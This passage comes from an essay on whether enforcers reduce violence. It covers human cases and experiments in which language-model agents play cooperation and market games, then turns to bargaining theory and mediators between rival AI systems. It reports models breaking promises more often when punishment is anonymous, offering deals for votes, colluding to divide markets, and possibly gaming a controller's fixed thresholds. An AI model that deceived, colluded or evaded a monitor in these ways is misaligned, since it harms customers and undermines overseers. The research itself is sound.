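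Fighting returned around 1970, a few years before Papua New Guinea became independent. Slower formal courts had been replacing the patrol officers' hearings, and the population was growing. Around 1990, fighters began using high-powered guns, and the wars became much deadlier. *Toward Peace* (2012), by the anthropologist Polly Wiessner and her Enga colleague Nitze Pupu, reports that after nearly two decades of heavy losses, clans turned increasingly to local courts where leaders negotiated compensation for the dead, and that wars became shorter and killed fewer people. The recovery was fragile, and dozens of men died in a single battle in Enga in February 2024.

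The Enga case suggests that a small outside force can stop wars quickly, at least when people want to stop fighting. But the clans were still willing to fight after a generation of peace. It is hard to tell how much of the later killing came from weaker enforcement, because guns and competition for land would have made any war worse.

The Haitian state lost control more recently. Gangs had long worked for politicians and businessmen, but they expanded rapidly after assassins killed President Jovenel Moïse in July 2021. In early 2024 an alliance of gangs attacked police stations and prisons and came to control most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. The United Nations mission recorded about 2,200 homicides in 2022 and 4,800 in 2023. For 2024, the UN counted at least 5,600 people killed in gang violence, or about 47 per 100,000 in a population of nearly 12 million.

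That is slightly below Jamaica's homicide rate in 2022, although Jamaica had a working government. Haiti's count is probably too low, because collecting information in gang-held areas is dangerous. The count also includes people killed by the police and by residents' self-defence groups. By the middle of 2025, operations against the gangs accounted for more than half of the recorded deaths and injuries. Haiti's rate therefore includes violence from the attempt to reverse the collapse as well as violence that the collapse allowed.

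The best-known argument on the other side comes from Somalia. Its central government fell in January 1991, and for years nothing replaced it across most of the country. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare from the government's last years with those from 2000 to 2005, and found that 14 had improved. Life expectancy rose from 46 to about 48 years, and infant deaths fell from 152 to 115 per thousand births. Literacy, school enrolment and income per person fell. Leeson argues that a sufficiently predatory state can be worse than none, and that Somalia had such a state under the dictator Siad Barre. He doesn't claim that Somalis were better off than they would have been under a good government.

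None of the 18 measures is a rate of killing. The comparison also leaves out most of the 1990s, including the civil war and famine that followed the government's fall and killed hundreds of thousands of people. Critics add that foreign aid, money sent home by Somalis abroad and cheaper medical technology could have improved health with or without a state. The economist Benjamin Powell and colleagues partly answered this objection by finding that Somalia had improved relative to many other African countries on several measures. But Barre's forces had killed tens of thousands of civilians in the north in the late 1980s, so Somalia was improving from an exceptionally bad starting point.

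Somalia still had enforcement when it had no government. The political scientist Ken Menkhaus describes a mix of clan elders, Islamic courts and guards hired by businessmen, which he calls "governance without government". Under customary law, a killer's kin often had to compensate the victim's kin, which gave kin groups a reason to restrain their own members. In the north, clan leaders also negotiated a new government for Somaliland, which became much safer than the south. Leeson's evidence is therefore better suited to comparing a murderous central enforcer with many local ones than to comparing enforcement with none.

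## Experiments with enforcers among AI agents

Researchers have begun to test enforcers on AI agents. In most of these experiments, several language models play a simple economic game for points, with and without an enforcer that can punish them. The researchers can replay the game and change one rule at a time, which historians of homicide cannot do. But the points are worth nothing outside the game, and all the models are older and weaker than the best available in late 2026.

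The usual test is a public goods game. In a typical version, each of five players gets 20 tokens a round and privately decides how many to put in a shared pool. The pool grows by 60 per cent and the players share it equally, so each token in it returns only 1.6 ÷ 5 = 0.32 tokens to each player, including the one who contributed it. If everyone contributes everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each ends with 20. A lone free-rider among four full contributors gets 20 + 0.32 × 80 = 45.6, while the others get 25.6.

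### A manager who can punish and reward

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, added a manager to this game and called the result the Hierarchical Game. The manager, one of the five agents, sees what each of the others contributed, while they see only the total. Each round it can spend up to 10 tokens from its own earnings on punishment and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from another agent, and each token spent on rewards gives another agent 3.

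An agent gains 20 × 0.68 = 13.6 tokens a round by contributing nothing. A manager can take away 15 of its tokens by spending 5 on punishment, which should deter it. The manager's full budget could deter two free-riders, but not all four workers if none of them contributed.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, usually running five 20-round games per set-up but sometimes only two. In groups of a single model, Grok's cooperation rate rose from 16 per cent without a manager to 100 per cent with one. Qwen's rose from 0 to between 56 and 76 per cent, depending on whether the manager was permanent, elected or replaced every round. An agent counts as cooperating if it contributes anything at all, so a rate of 100 per cent doesn't mean that every agent contributed all it had. Even with a manager, 13 to 33 per cent of Qwen's stated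 intentions still differed substantially from what it then contributed.

The manager probably caused little of these increases. Agents in the managed games could send each other messages, but agents in the unmanaged games couldn't. Seyedin and colleagues also ran games with messages but no manager, which allow a fairer comparison. The table shows cooperation rates without a manager, in per cent.

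| Model | No messages, first set of games | No messages, second set | Public and private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 55.5 | 93 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64 | 97 | 100 |
| Grok 3 | 16 | 4.5 | 95 |
| Qwen Plus | 0 | 0 | 62 |

With messages alone, Grok reached 95 per cent and Qwen 62 per cent. Adding a manager then raised Grok's rate by 5 points, while the change in Qwen's ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 14. The results are noisy. The two columns without messages cover the same models under the same rules, yet DeepSeek's rate differs between them by 33 points and Gemini's by about 40.

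Mixed groups provide better evidence of the manager's effect, because their members could talk whether or not they had a manager. Each group contained five of the six models. With an elected manager, every mix cooperated at 99 or 100 per cent. Without one, the mix that left out Qwen reached 99.5 per cent, but the five that included it reached only 80.5 to 90. One agent that never contributes lowers a five-agent group's rate by 20 points, so Qwen's free-riding could account for much of the difference. In the groups that also contained Grok, both models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round. Four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent cooperating without a manager. The results without a manager come from only two games per mix, but they suggest that an enforcer is most useful in groups with a persistent free-rider and too few steady cooperators.

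It is less clear how the managers achieved this. In six further set-ups, a permanent manager running on one model oversaw four workers running on another. The groups cooperated at rates of 91 to 100 per cent, although the managers spent nothing on punishment or rewards. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the agents may have talked each other into cooperating. Testing a manager with no powers would have separated these explanations, but the researchers didn't do this.

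The researchers conclude from these set-ups that the workers' model matters more than the manager's. But Qwen workers cooperated at 91 to 95 per cent under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, compared with 56 to 76 per cent under a Qwen manager. Claude workers under a Qwen manager contributed about 10 tokens each, half of what Claude agents gave when they could talk and had no manager. This suggests that a bad manager may be worse than none, though the evidence is weak because there were only two games per pairing.

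### Paying, hiding and electing the manager

The Hierarchical Game also tests what agents will do to become the enforcer. When the job was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals, at rates of 20 and 12 per 100 agent-rounds (an agent-round is one agent playing one round). When the job paid 5 tokens a round, those rates rose to 23.8 and 26, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also offered deals, at rates between 1.4 and 7.2. GPT-4o offered none in either case.

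Seyedin and colleagues compare this dealmaking to corruption, but their category of deals seems broad. In one of their examples, Qwen offers to contribute 10 tokens if the recipient does the same, which is ordinary cooperation. They haven't checked their automatic sorting of messages against human judgement. The agents honoured only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could follow from vote to reward, so a candidate couldn't rely on deals to win the job. Groups managed by Claude, one of the most active dealmakers, still earned the most.

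Secrecy had a smaller effect. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a promise about their contributions when everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, but they broke between 2 and 4.3 per cent of their promises when punished agents didn't know who had punished them. Qwen broke about 21 per cent in both conditions. The small increases could be due to chance, given how much cooperation rates varied between identical set-ups.

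Elections almost never removed a manager. Agents voted every five rounds, and the candidate with the most votes won. Single-model groups kept their first elected manager in all 27 elections. Mixed groups changed managers in 4 of 48 elections, with the job passing between Claude and Grok. Incumbents won without unanimous support because the other candidates split the opposing vote. Many of these groups were already cooperating almost fully and had little reason to change managers. The result is more worrying for the Qwen groups, which kept the same manager even though cooperation stayed well below that level.

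### An outside controller against collusion

The manager in the Hierarchical Game is a player with its own earnings. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) instead used an outside program that follows published rules and earns nothing. Their agents run two competing firms that sell the same two goods. Each firm decides every round how much of each good to make, and prices fall as total output rises.

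The firms can raise their profits by dividing the market. Suppose the price of each good is 100 minus half the total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. Two competing firms would each make 40 units of each good, sell them at 60 and earn 1,600 a round. If the firms instead take one good each and make 60 units of it, each firm earns 1,800, and customers get fewer units at a higher price of 70. Earlier research found language models settling into this arrangement without anyone suggesting it or any direct communication.

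The controller looks for signs of such a division, like a firm concentrating on one good or dominating its market. It first issues a warning, then takes 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the firm's profit for the round, and as a last resort suspends the firm for several rounds. Firms can earn back their good standing. In the example above, a 35 per cent fine would cost a firm 630, more than three times the 200 it gained by colluding. By the deterrence condition, the fine should work if the controller imposes it in about a third of the rounds in which the firms collude.

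The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs in each condition. Severe collusion occurred in 45 runs without rules, in 40 when each agent's instructions banned collusion, and in 5 with the controller. The controller reduced average collusion in all six pairings.

The written ban had mixed effects. On a scale from 0 to 4, it lowered the average collusion score of the Grok pair from 3.2 to 2.4 but raised that of the GPT-5 Mini pair from 2.9 to 3.6. Many agents responded to being punished and not just to the threat, since the controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines.

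This is the strongest result in favour of a central enforcer among AI agents, but the measure of success favours the controller. The controller punished firms for specialising and for dominating a market, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then scored collusion by the same two behaviours. Agents that found another way to keep prices high could have avoided both the fines and a high collusion score. Total profits fell by about 16 per cent, as they should if competition increased, but the fines caused part of that fall. The researchers warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and they tested only two firms at a time.

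### Punishment by other members of the group

Some experiments have no manager or controller and let the players punish one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven copies of one model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and one whose members couldn't. A punishment cost 1 token and took 3 from its target, while a reward cost 1 and gave 1. The agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so they couldn't build reputations.

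The researchers ran five games for most models, but only one each for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high setting. They compared the results with an earlier experiment on people. In the table, free-riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | near 0 (final rounds) | 1.66 |
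| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

O1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. They contributed less than the other models, as the paper's title suggests. But the reasoning models all came from OpenAI, and they behaved quite differently from one another. At its medium setting, for example, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode.

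Most of the models that contributed a lot also chose the group with sanctions, but this doesn't show that sanctions made them contribute. The agents picked their own group, and cooperative models may be more likely to choose the one with rules. Llama's behaviour supports this explanation, since its average contribution was still 18.8 in a game where a punishment took only 1 token instead of 3. The models also rewarded more often than they punished, whereas people did the opposite.

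Punishment can also leave a group worse off than free-riding would. Agents using o3-mini at its high setting earned an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Without punishment, their contributions should have earned them about 47.5, so punishment destroyed roughly 10 tokens per agent per round. This result comes from a single game.

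Peer punishment greatly increases people's contributions in a standard game. By the last round, they contribute an average of about 3 tokens out of 20 without punishment and about 15 with it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) repeated the experiment with groups of four AI agents, using six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5. Punishment lowered the agents' final contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

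One reason may be that the agents often punished the wrong players. Three of the six model sizes tended to punish high contributors more than low ones, as people do in some societies. This wasn't revenge, since agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish others in the next round. The largest model did tend to punish low contributors, but its contributions still fell slightly. Teo treats the findings about who was punished as tentative because they changed with the wording of the instructions. The software also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer.

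Another reason is that these models barely adjusted as the game went on. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and give less each round as they see others free-ride. The Qwen models held steady or gave slightly more, and ended with between 8 and 16 tokens even without punishment, so punishment had less free-riding to reduce. Agents that don't learn from earlier rounds also won't learn from being punished.

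Peer punishment did work in a smaller experiment. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, had eight agents running on Llama-3-70B share restaurant bills and choose between cheap and expensive meals. Some agents ordered expensive meals until someone punished them. These agents disappeared when a punishment reduced their payoff by three or six times as much as it reduced the punisher's, but they took over when the researchers let the model decide the size of both reductions. However, the researchers had assigned each agent a strategy, such as always punishing, and a formula made agents likely to copy whichever strategy earned more. The six simulations therefore show that punishment is advantageous under those rules, but provide little evidence about whether language models would choose to punish.

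### Why the results conflict

A central enforcer can apply one rule to everyone. The controller in the market experiment used fixed thresholds, so a firm could work out how to avoid a fine. An agent in a Qwen 2.5 group, by contrast, might lose tokens for contributing too much. Groups that punish their best contributors most can't meet the deterrence condition.

Someone also has to pay for enforcement. In Teo's game, turning a complete free-rider into a full contributor would bring each of the other three players 8 tokens a round, no matter who paid for the punishment. Each would therefore prefer that someone else pay. Making one agent responsible stops the agents from leaving punishment to one another, but the manager in the Hierarchical Game still lost a token for every token it spent. The market controller paid nothing, so it is a poor guide to an enforcer that would need costly computing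 power or weapons.

Contributions vary at least as much between models as between institutions. Without a manager or messages, Claude always contributed something and Qwen Plus never did. A single result for "AI agents" therefore means little, and the same enforcer might be unnecessary in one group and ineffective in another.

The agents' instructions may also affect how well enforcement works. The agents in the Hierarchical Game were told to maximise their own earnings, and the firms in the market experiment had the goal of maximising profit. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no explicit goal, and the Qwen 2.5 agents in the main punishment comparison had none either. An agent told to earn as much as possible has a clear reason to avoid a fine, while one without that instruction may contribute an amount that seems reasonable and ignore the penalties. If so, enforcement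 should work better on AI systems that pursue their goals single-mindedly, which are also the ones people worry about most.

None of these experiments compared a central enforcer with peer punishment while keeping the model, the instructions and the cost of punishment the same. Until someone does that, we can't say how much each of these differences contributes to the results.

### Free-riding, collusion and attack

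The worst a worker can do in the Hierarchical Game is keep its tokens and lie about it. It can't rob another agent, disable the manager or build up strength for a later fight. The closest thing to an attack in any of the public goods games is punishment, which lets one agent destroy another's earnings. When the Qwen 2.5 agents could punish, some punished the players who were helping them most.

The market experiment is even further from peacekeeping. Two firms that divide a market have in effect agreed to leave each other alone at their customers' expense, and the controller succeeded by making them compete again. A competition regulator should do that, but an enforcer meant to prevent conflict among AI systems would often want rivals to leave each other alone. A rule that punishes them when they seem too peaceful could push them back into a contest. The controller's success is evidence that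 AI agents respond to fines, but not that fines make them less hostile to one another.

Two earlier projects did let agents attack. In *Escaping the State of Nature*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, Long (2019) trained agents with Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. The agents moved around a grid, where they could farm their own land or invade a neighbour's for a quick gain. Long reports that they learned to cooperate once he let them take account of how their opponents were learning and vote to establish a sovereign, which worked by changing the agents' rewards. Since these programs do whatever brings them the most reward, the result doesn't show whether agents would accept an enforcer they had the power to resist.

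Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, put nine agents running on GPT-3.5-turbo in a world with little food, where they could farm, trade or rob each other. A victim could resist or submit to the robber in exchange for protection. Across 85 runs, robberies fell from 39 to 4 per cent of all actions once every agent had submitted to a single ruler, while farming and trade increased.

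Dai and colleagues had written much of this Hobbesian story into the rules. Submission was permanent, and when an agent submitted, all its own subordinates passed to the new superior. Groups could therefore merge but never split, which made a single ruler the likely outcome. Subordinates weren't allowed to resist their superiors, so some of the fall in violent robberies, from 31 per cent of actions to 1 per cent, was automatic. The researchers also compared earlier days with later ones in the same runs, without a matching group that stayed ungoverned. The peace also depended on a technical setting, as the agents did nothing but rob and resist when the researchers restricted the model to its more probable responses.

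## Making agreements hold between armed rivals

Police can restrain a robber because they are much stronger than he is. An AI system that runs a country's defences or a large company's computing network might be able to badly damage anyone who tried to punish it, as a medieval prince could. Peace among such rivals depends largely on whether they can make deals and trust each other to keep them.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would be cheaper

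War destroys lives and property, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it produces. The political scientist James Fearon put the puzzle of why they fight anyway at the centre of the standard modern account of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that the lack of a world government explains why states are able to fight, but not why they fail to find a deal that both would prefer.

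Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each of them 10. Each therefore expects

0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

from fighting. Any split that gives both sides more than 40 is better than war for both, so A's share can be anything between 40 and 60. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It exists whatever the odds, provided that war is costly, the sides can divide the stake, and neither of them likes to gamble.

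Private information is one reason rivals miss the range. If A and B each believe they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 60 from a war, and no split of 100 can satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know about their forces, but each gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if his side attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians wouldn't have believed its claims of strength, and explaining its plan of attack would have helped them counter it.

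Fearon's evidence suggests some caution about this mechanism. If hidden strength often mattered, leaders should lower their estimate of their own chances when an opponent refuses to back down. He knew of no international crisis in which this had clearly happened, though leaders often revised their view of how willing an opponent was to fight.

The other reason is a commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. Suppose A is growing stronger and will soon have an 80 per cent chance of winning. A will then expect 70 from a war, so it will accept no less than 70 in a deal, leaving B with at most 30. B can expect 40 from fighting now, so it fights. A would promise an even split to prevent this, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong.

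B attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects A to attack later. Hobbes's farmer, by contrast, strikes first because he can't be sure of his neighbour's intentions. Better communication wouldn't help here, because B already understands A perfectly.

A reliable guarantee of an even split would stop the war, since both sides would get 50 instead of 40. The guarantor would have to make A expect a penalty of more than 20 for attacking after it had grown strong. War would then bring A less than the 50 it already had, so its threats would not be credible. A could also stop the war without a guarantor by giving B more than 10 in advance or by limiting its own growth. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack.

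Conceding something to a rival is risky when it would make the rival stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently because he thought he needed them to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. AI systems would face the same problem with computing power, since a rival that received more of it in a settlement would be stronger in the next dispute.

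An advantage in striking first can also make a stable deal impossible. Suppose again that the odds are even, but that whoever attacks by surprise wins 65 per cent of the time. A surprise attack is then worth 55, so each side needs more than 55 to leave the other alone, but there is only 100 to divide. If surprise raises the odds only to 55 per cent, each side needs more than 45, and a narrow range of deals remains possible. Fearon doubts that this problem often causes wars by itself. He doubts that it did so even in 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first. A first-strike advantage probably makes other disputes harder to settle. Nobody knows how large the advantage would be in a cyberattack by one advanced AI system on another.

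Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. Rivals could draw lots for them, as Mafia bosses have reportedly done for construction contracts. But this works only if the loser accepts the result, which is why Powell (2006), who further developed Fearon's theory, treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem too. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the theory to states racing to build superintelligence and describes commitment problems as the more serious danger.

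### What a mediator without force can do

A third party that carries information between rivals might solve the first of Fearon's problems without an army. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) found in *Mediation and Peace* that a mediator can prevent exactly as many wars as an arbitrator who can enforce rulings.

In their model, shown here with illustrative numbers, two sides dispute a stake of 100, and a war destroys 20 of it. Each side is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own type. If two sides of the same type fight, each expects to get 40. If a strong side fights a weak one, the strong side expects 64 and the weak side 16.

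A strong side that doesn't know its rival's strength expects 52 from a war, the average of 64 against a weak rival and 40 against a strong one, so it rejects an even split. A third party could offer strong sides more, but then weak ones would claim to be strong. To discourage that lie, the third party has to let some wars happen. When both sides claim to be strong, it proposes an even split 43 per cent of the time and otherwise walks away, and they fight.

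The arbitrator and the mediator differ when one side is strong and the other weak. The arbitrator gives the strong side about 60. That ruling has to be compulsory, because a strong side that learns its rival is weak would rather fight for 64. A mediator can't compel anyone, so it proposes 64 to 36 about 69 per cent of the time and an even split the rest of the time. The strong side accepts 64 willingly. When the mediator offers it an even split, it can't tell whether its rival is strong or weak. Given how often the mediator makes that offer to each kind of pair, the chance that the rival is weak is about 42 per cent, and fighting is worth

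0.42 × 64 + 0.58 × 40 ≈ 50,

which is no better than accepting. On average the strong side gets about 60 from a weak rival, as it would from the arbitrator.

With these numbers, the formulas of Hörner and colleagues give the following chances of war:

| Arrangement | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| Best single offer, with no information exchanged | 50% |
| Direct talks in which both sides tell the truth | 21% |
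| Mediator | 14% |
| Arbitrator | 14% |

Direct talks do worse than mediation because a weak side that admits its weakness reveals it to its rival. Mediation's advantage therefore depends on the mediator hearing each side privately and not revealing what it heard. The mediator must also be unbiased. In the model, it has no money to offer and no private information of its own.

The hardest condition to meet is that the mediator must be willing to stop mediating when it could still try to make peace. If both sides expect it to keep trying, a weak side will exaggerate its strength, and mediation will work no better than direct talks. Professional mediators may find it hard to let a war start in order to encourage honesty in other disputes. A program could follow such a rule more reliably, if both sides could check that it was the program they had agreed on. That would strengthen the case for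 the kind of confidential AI negotiators that Forethought proposes.

But the model contains no commitment problem. The sides divide the stake once, their strength never changes, and an accepted deal holds. In the earlier example, where B fights because A is growing stronger, a mediator has nothing to find out. B needs a guarantor, and the finding that mediators do as well as arbitrators gives no reason to think B can do without one.

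### A ban on private war without an army

On 7 August 1495 the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of hundreds of German princes, lords and cities, outlawed private war. Until then a nobleman with a legal grievance could lawfully pursue it by force if he first sent his opponent a formal declaration. But according to Deutschlandmuseum's *No more robber barons*, some knights used feuds and robbery to frighten travellers into paying them for protection. The princes and cities pressed King Maximilian I to act.

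Maximilian I's Perpetual Peace of 1495 forbade anyone of any rank to make war on another, declare a feud, besiege a town or shelter people who did. Disputes had to go to court. Rulers had issued similar bans several times since 1467, but Baumbach notes in *Ewiger Landfrieden 1495* that this was the first permanent one, and that the king and a small group of princes set up a new Imperial Chamber Court alongside it.

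The court had no army. *Imperial Reform (1495)*, a translated text in German History in Documents and Images, shows how Maximilian meant to enforce the peace. The main penalty was the imperial ban, which let anyone seize the offender and his property without legal risk. The ban also cancelled any agreement to help him and returned his lands to his feudal lord. If someone was robbed or attacked, everyone nearby whom the victim called on had to chase the attacker as though they had been injured themselves. When an offender held a fortress, the matter went to the king and the annual assembly of princes and cities, which had to send help.

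This is probably the closest historical precedent for a coalition of armed AI systems that jointly restrains attackers. The members kept their weapons, and a shared court decided whom to use them against. Each member also had the usual incentive to let the others pay. The same assembly approved a tax, the Common Penny, to fund defence and public order, but the tax failed, as did all the Empire's later attempts at fiscal reform.

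Feuding declined slowly. The new institutions took a generation or more to become secure, and in 1512 the Empire added regional groups of members. *The decline of the feud* (Zmora, 1998) dates the end of the last knightly feud to only a few years before 1574, so private war outlasted the ban by about seventy years.

Even that may not be mostly due to the ban. In 1574 Lazarus von Schwendi, a military commander and imperial councillor, reported to Emperor Maximilian II on how the Germans had become more peaceful over the previous century. He credited better manners, schools and especially the printing press, and only then the "very wise assistance" of earlier emperors. A councillor writing to an emperor had good reason to put the emperors first, which makhis ranking more believable. But he was one observer without figures, and he couldn't know how much feuding there would have been without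 the courts. His explanation is close to Eisner's view that schooling and discipline helped to reduce homicide.

The peace also constrained weak members more than strong ones. A knight who defied the court faced his neighbours and perhaps a prince's army, but a major prince could field an army of his own. From 1618 to 1648 the Empire's members fought one another, with foreign allies on both sides, in one of the most destructive wars in European history. A similar arrangement among AI systems might control minor attackers long before it could control the most powerful members, and it could take longer to work than the pace of AI development allows.

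### Peacekeepers

United Nations peacekeepers are modern guarantors with little force of their own. They usually arrive with the main parties' consent, often after a ceasefire, and are rarely strong enough to defeat either side. They watch troop movements and patrol between the forces, which makes a surprise attack harder and reassures each side that the other isn't preparing one.

Håvard Hegre, Lisa Hultman and Håvard Nygård (2019) estimated how UN peacekeeping missions affected the outbreak, escalation, length and return of civil wars, and then simulated other policies for 2001 to 2013. They calculated that if the UN had spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates, major armed conflict would have been up to two-thirds less common than with no peacekeepers, and 150,000 fewer people would have died, at a cost of about $1.3 million per life saved. Barbara Walter, Lise Morjé Howard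 and Page Fortna (2021) reviewed the statistical research and found that almost all of it links peacekeeping to less violence or longer peace. Fortna had earlier estimated that peacekeepers cut the risk of a civil war restarting by more than half.

Fortna found that UN peacekeepers tend to go where peace is harder to keep, which would make them look less effective than they are. But a mission also needs some cooperation from the parties, and researchers can't fully measure how much the parties wanted peace, so peacekeepers may get credit for peace that would have lasted anyway.

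Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti (2008) compared countries that received UN missions with similar countries that didn't. They found that peace after a civil war lasted longer where the UN had sent a mission, but found no sign that missions shortened wars still in progress. This is roughly what Fearon's theory would predict. Observers can help rivals keep a deal by making cheating visible, but they can do little before the rivals have made one.

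The guarantor also has to stay for an agreement to hold. In October 2025 UN officials said they would cut about a quarter of their peacekeeping troops and police, or 13,000 to 14,000 people, because of a funding shortfall caused mainly by the United States. The Security Council had voted that August to end the mission in southern Lebanon on 31 December 2026. The budget cuts show that an outside guarantee can lapse for reasons unrelated to the rivals' behaviour, and B in the earlier example would have to allow for that before laying down its weapons. Events in the countries that lost troops didn't cause these cuts, so they may eventually give researchers a better test of peacekeeping, much as police strikes did for policing.

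### Mediators and contracts for AI agents

Unlike states, AI agents may be able to delegate their moves to a mediator program. The program chooses moves for everyone who delegated, following a rule that all the players know in advance.

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of a social dilemma. If both players delegate to the mediator, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on that player's behalf. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

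| | Other defects | Other cooperates | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Cooperate | −5 | 2 | −5 |
| Delegate | 0 | 7 | 2 |

Without the mediator, both players defect and get 0. With it, delegating is never worse than defecting, and is better when the other player also delegates, because both then get 2. Neither can gain by backing out alone, so game theorists call the outcome a mediated equilibrium. The mediator prevents players who stay out from exploiting a player who delegated, but it doesn't fine them.

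Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a player that expects the other to defect loses nothing by defecting too. The mediator also needs a rule that players will accept. When Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator only to maximise the players' total reward, agents sometimes refused to delegate to it or exploited those that had. The researchers fixed this by adding each agent's incentives to the mediator's training.

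The scheme relies on the mediator controlling the move, so that a player can't delegate and then secretly defect. Armed rivals would have to give the program real control over the weapons or networks in question and keep no hidden reserve. A state that could verify such a handover would already have solved much of its commitment problem.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mediators with other ways of supporting cooperation among language models. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They played four social dilemmas and were instructed to maximise their own points.

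In the contract condition, players could agree to payments that depended on what each did. Suppose both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim 0. If they sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its victim 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the victim with 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. The models wrote the contracts and the mediators' rules themselves and voted on which to use.

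The researchers also tried repeating the game with the same partner, and changing partners while showing each player's past behaviour. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users switch |
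|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partners' own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators worked best in the mixed population, though the margins of error are wide and the mediator's lead over repetition could be due to chance. Weaker models account for much of the shortfall. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with mediators, partly because it often failed to delegate even to a good one. The gains from contracts were sometimes uneven. Claude averaged 0.56 under them and Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

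In the experiment, software carried out every contract payment automatically, so in effect it was an enforcer that caught every violation and never made a mistake. The good results for contracts therefore aren't evidence that AI agents can do without an enforcer. Mediators had a similar advantage, since no agent could take back a move it had delegated.

Repetition did almost as well without enforcement after the population adapted. That is encouraging for AI systems that will deal with the same partners many times. But repetition works because a betrayed player can retaliate in the next round. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition can't protect them, because the first victim is dead and can't retaliate. It would fail for the same reason if one AI system could permanently disable another in a single attack.

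### Deals that need no enforcer

*When Would AGIs Engage in Conflict?* (Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, 2022) considers the possibility that very capable AI systems might be able to bind themselves. A system might let a rival inspect its code to prove how strong it is and what it intends, or change itself so that it couldn't break a deal. These abilities would address both of Fearon's causes of war. In the example with the rising power, A could remove B's reason to attack by modifying itself so that it would never demand more than 50 and showing B the modification. Clifton and his co-authors still think that capable systems could end up in costly conflicts.

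One difficulty is checking the promise. B would need to know that the code it inspected is the code that runs A's weapons, that A has no unmodified copy elsewhere, and that A's owners can't replace the code later. A state faces similar doubts when it inspects a rival's arsenal, but software is much easier to copy and hide than a missile.

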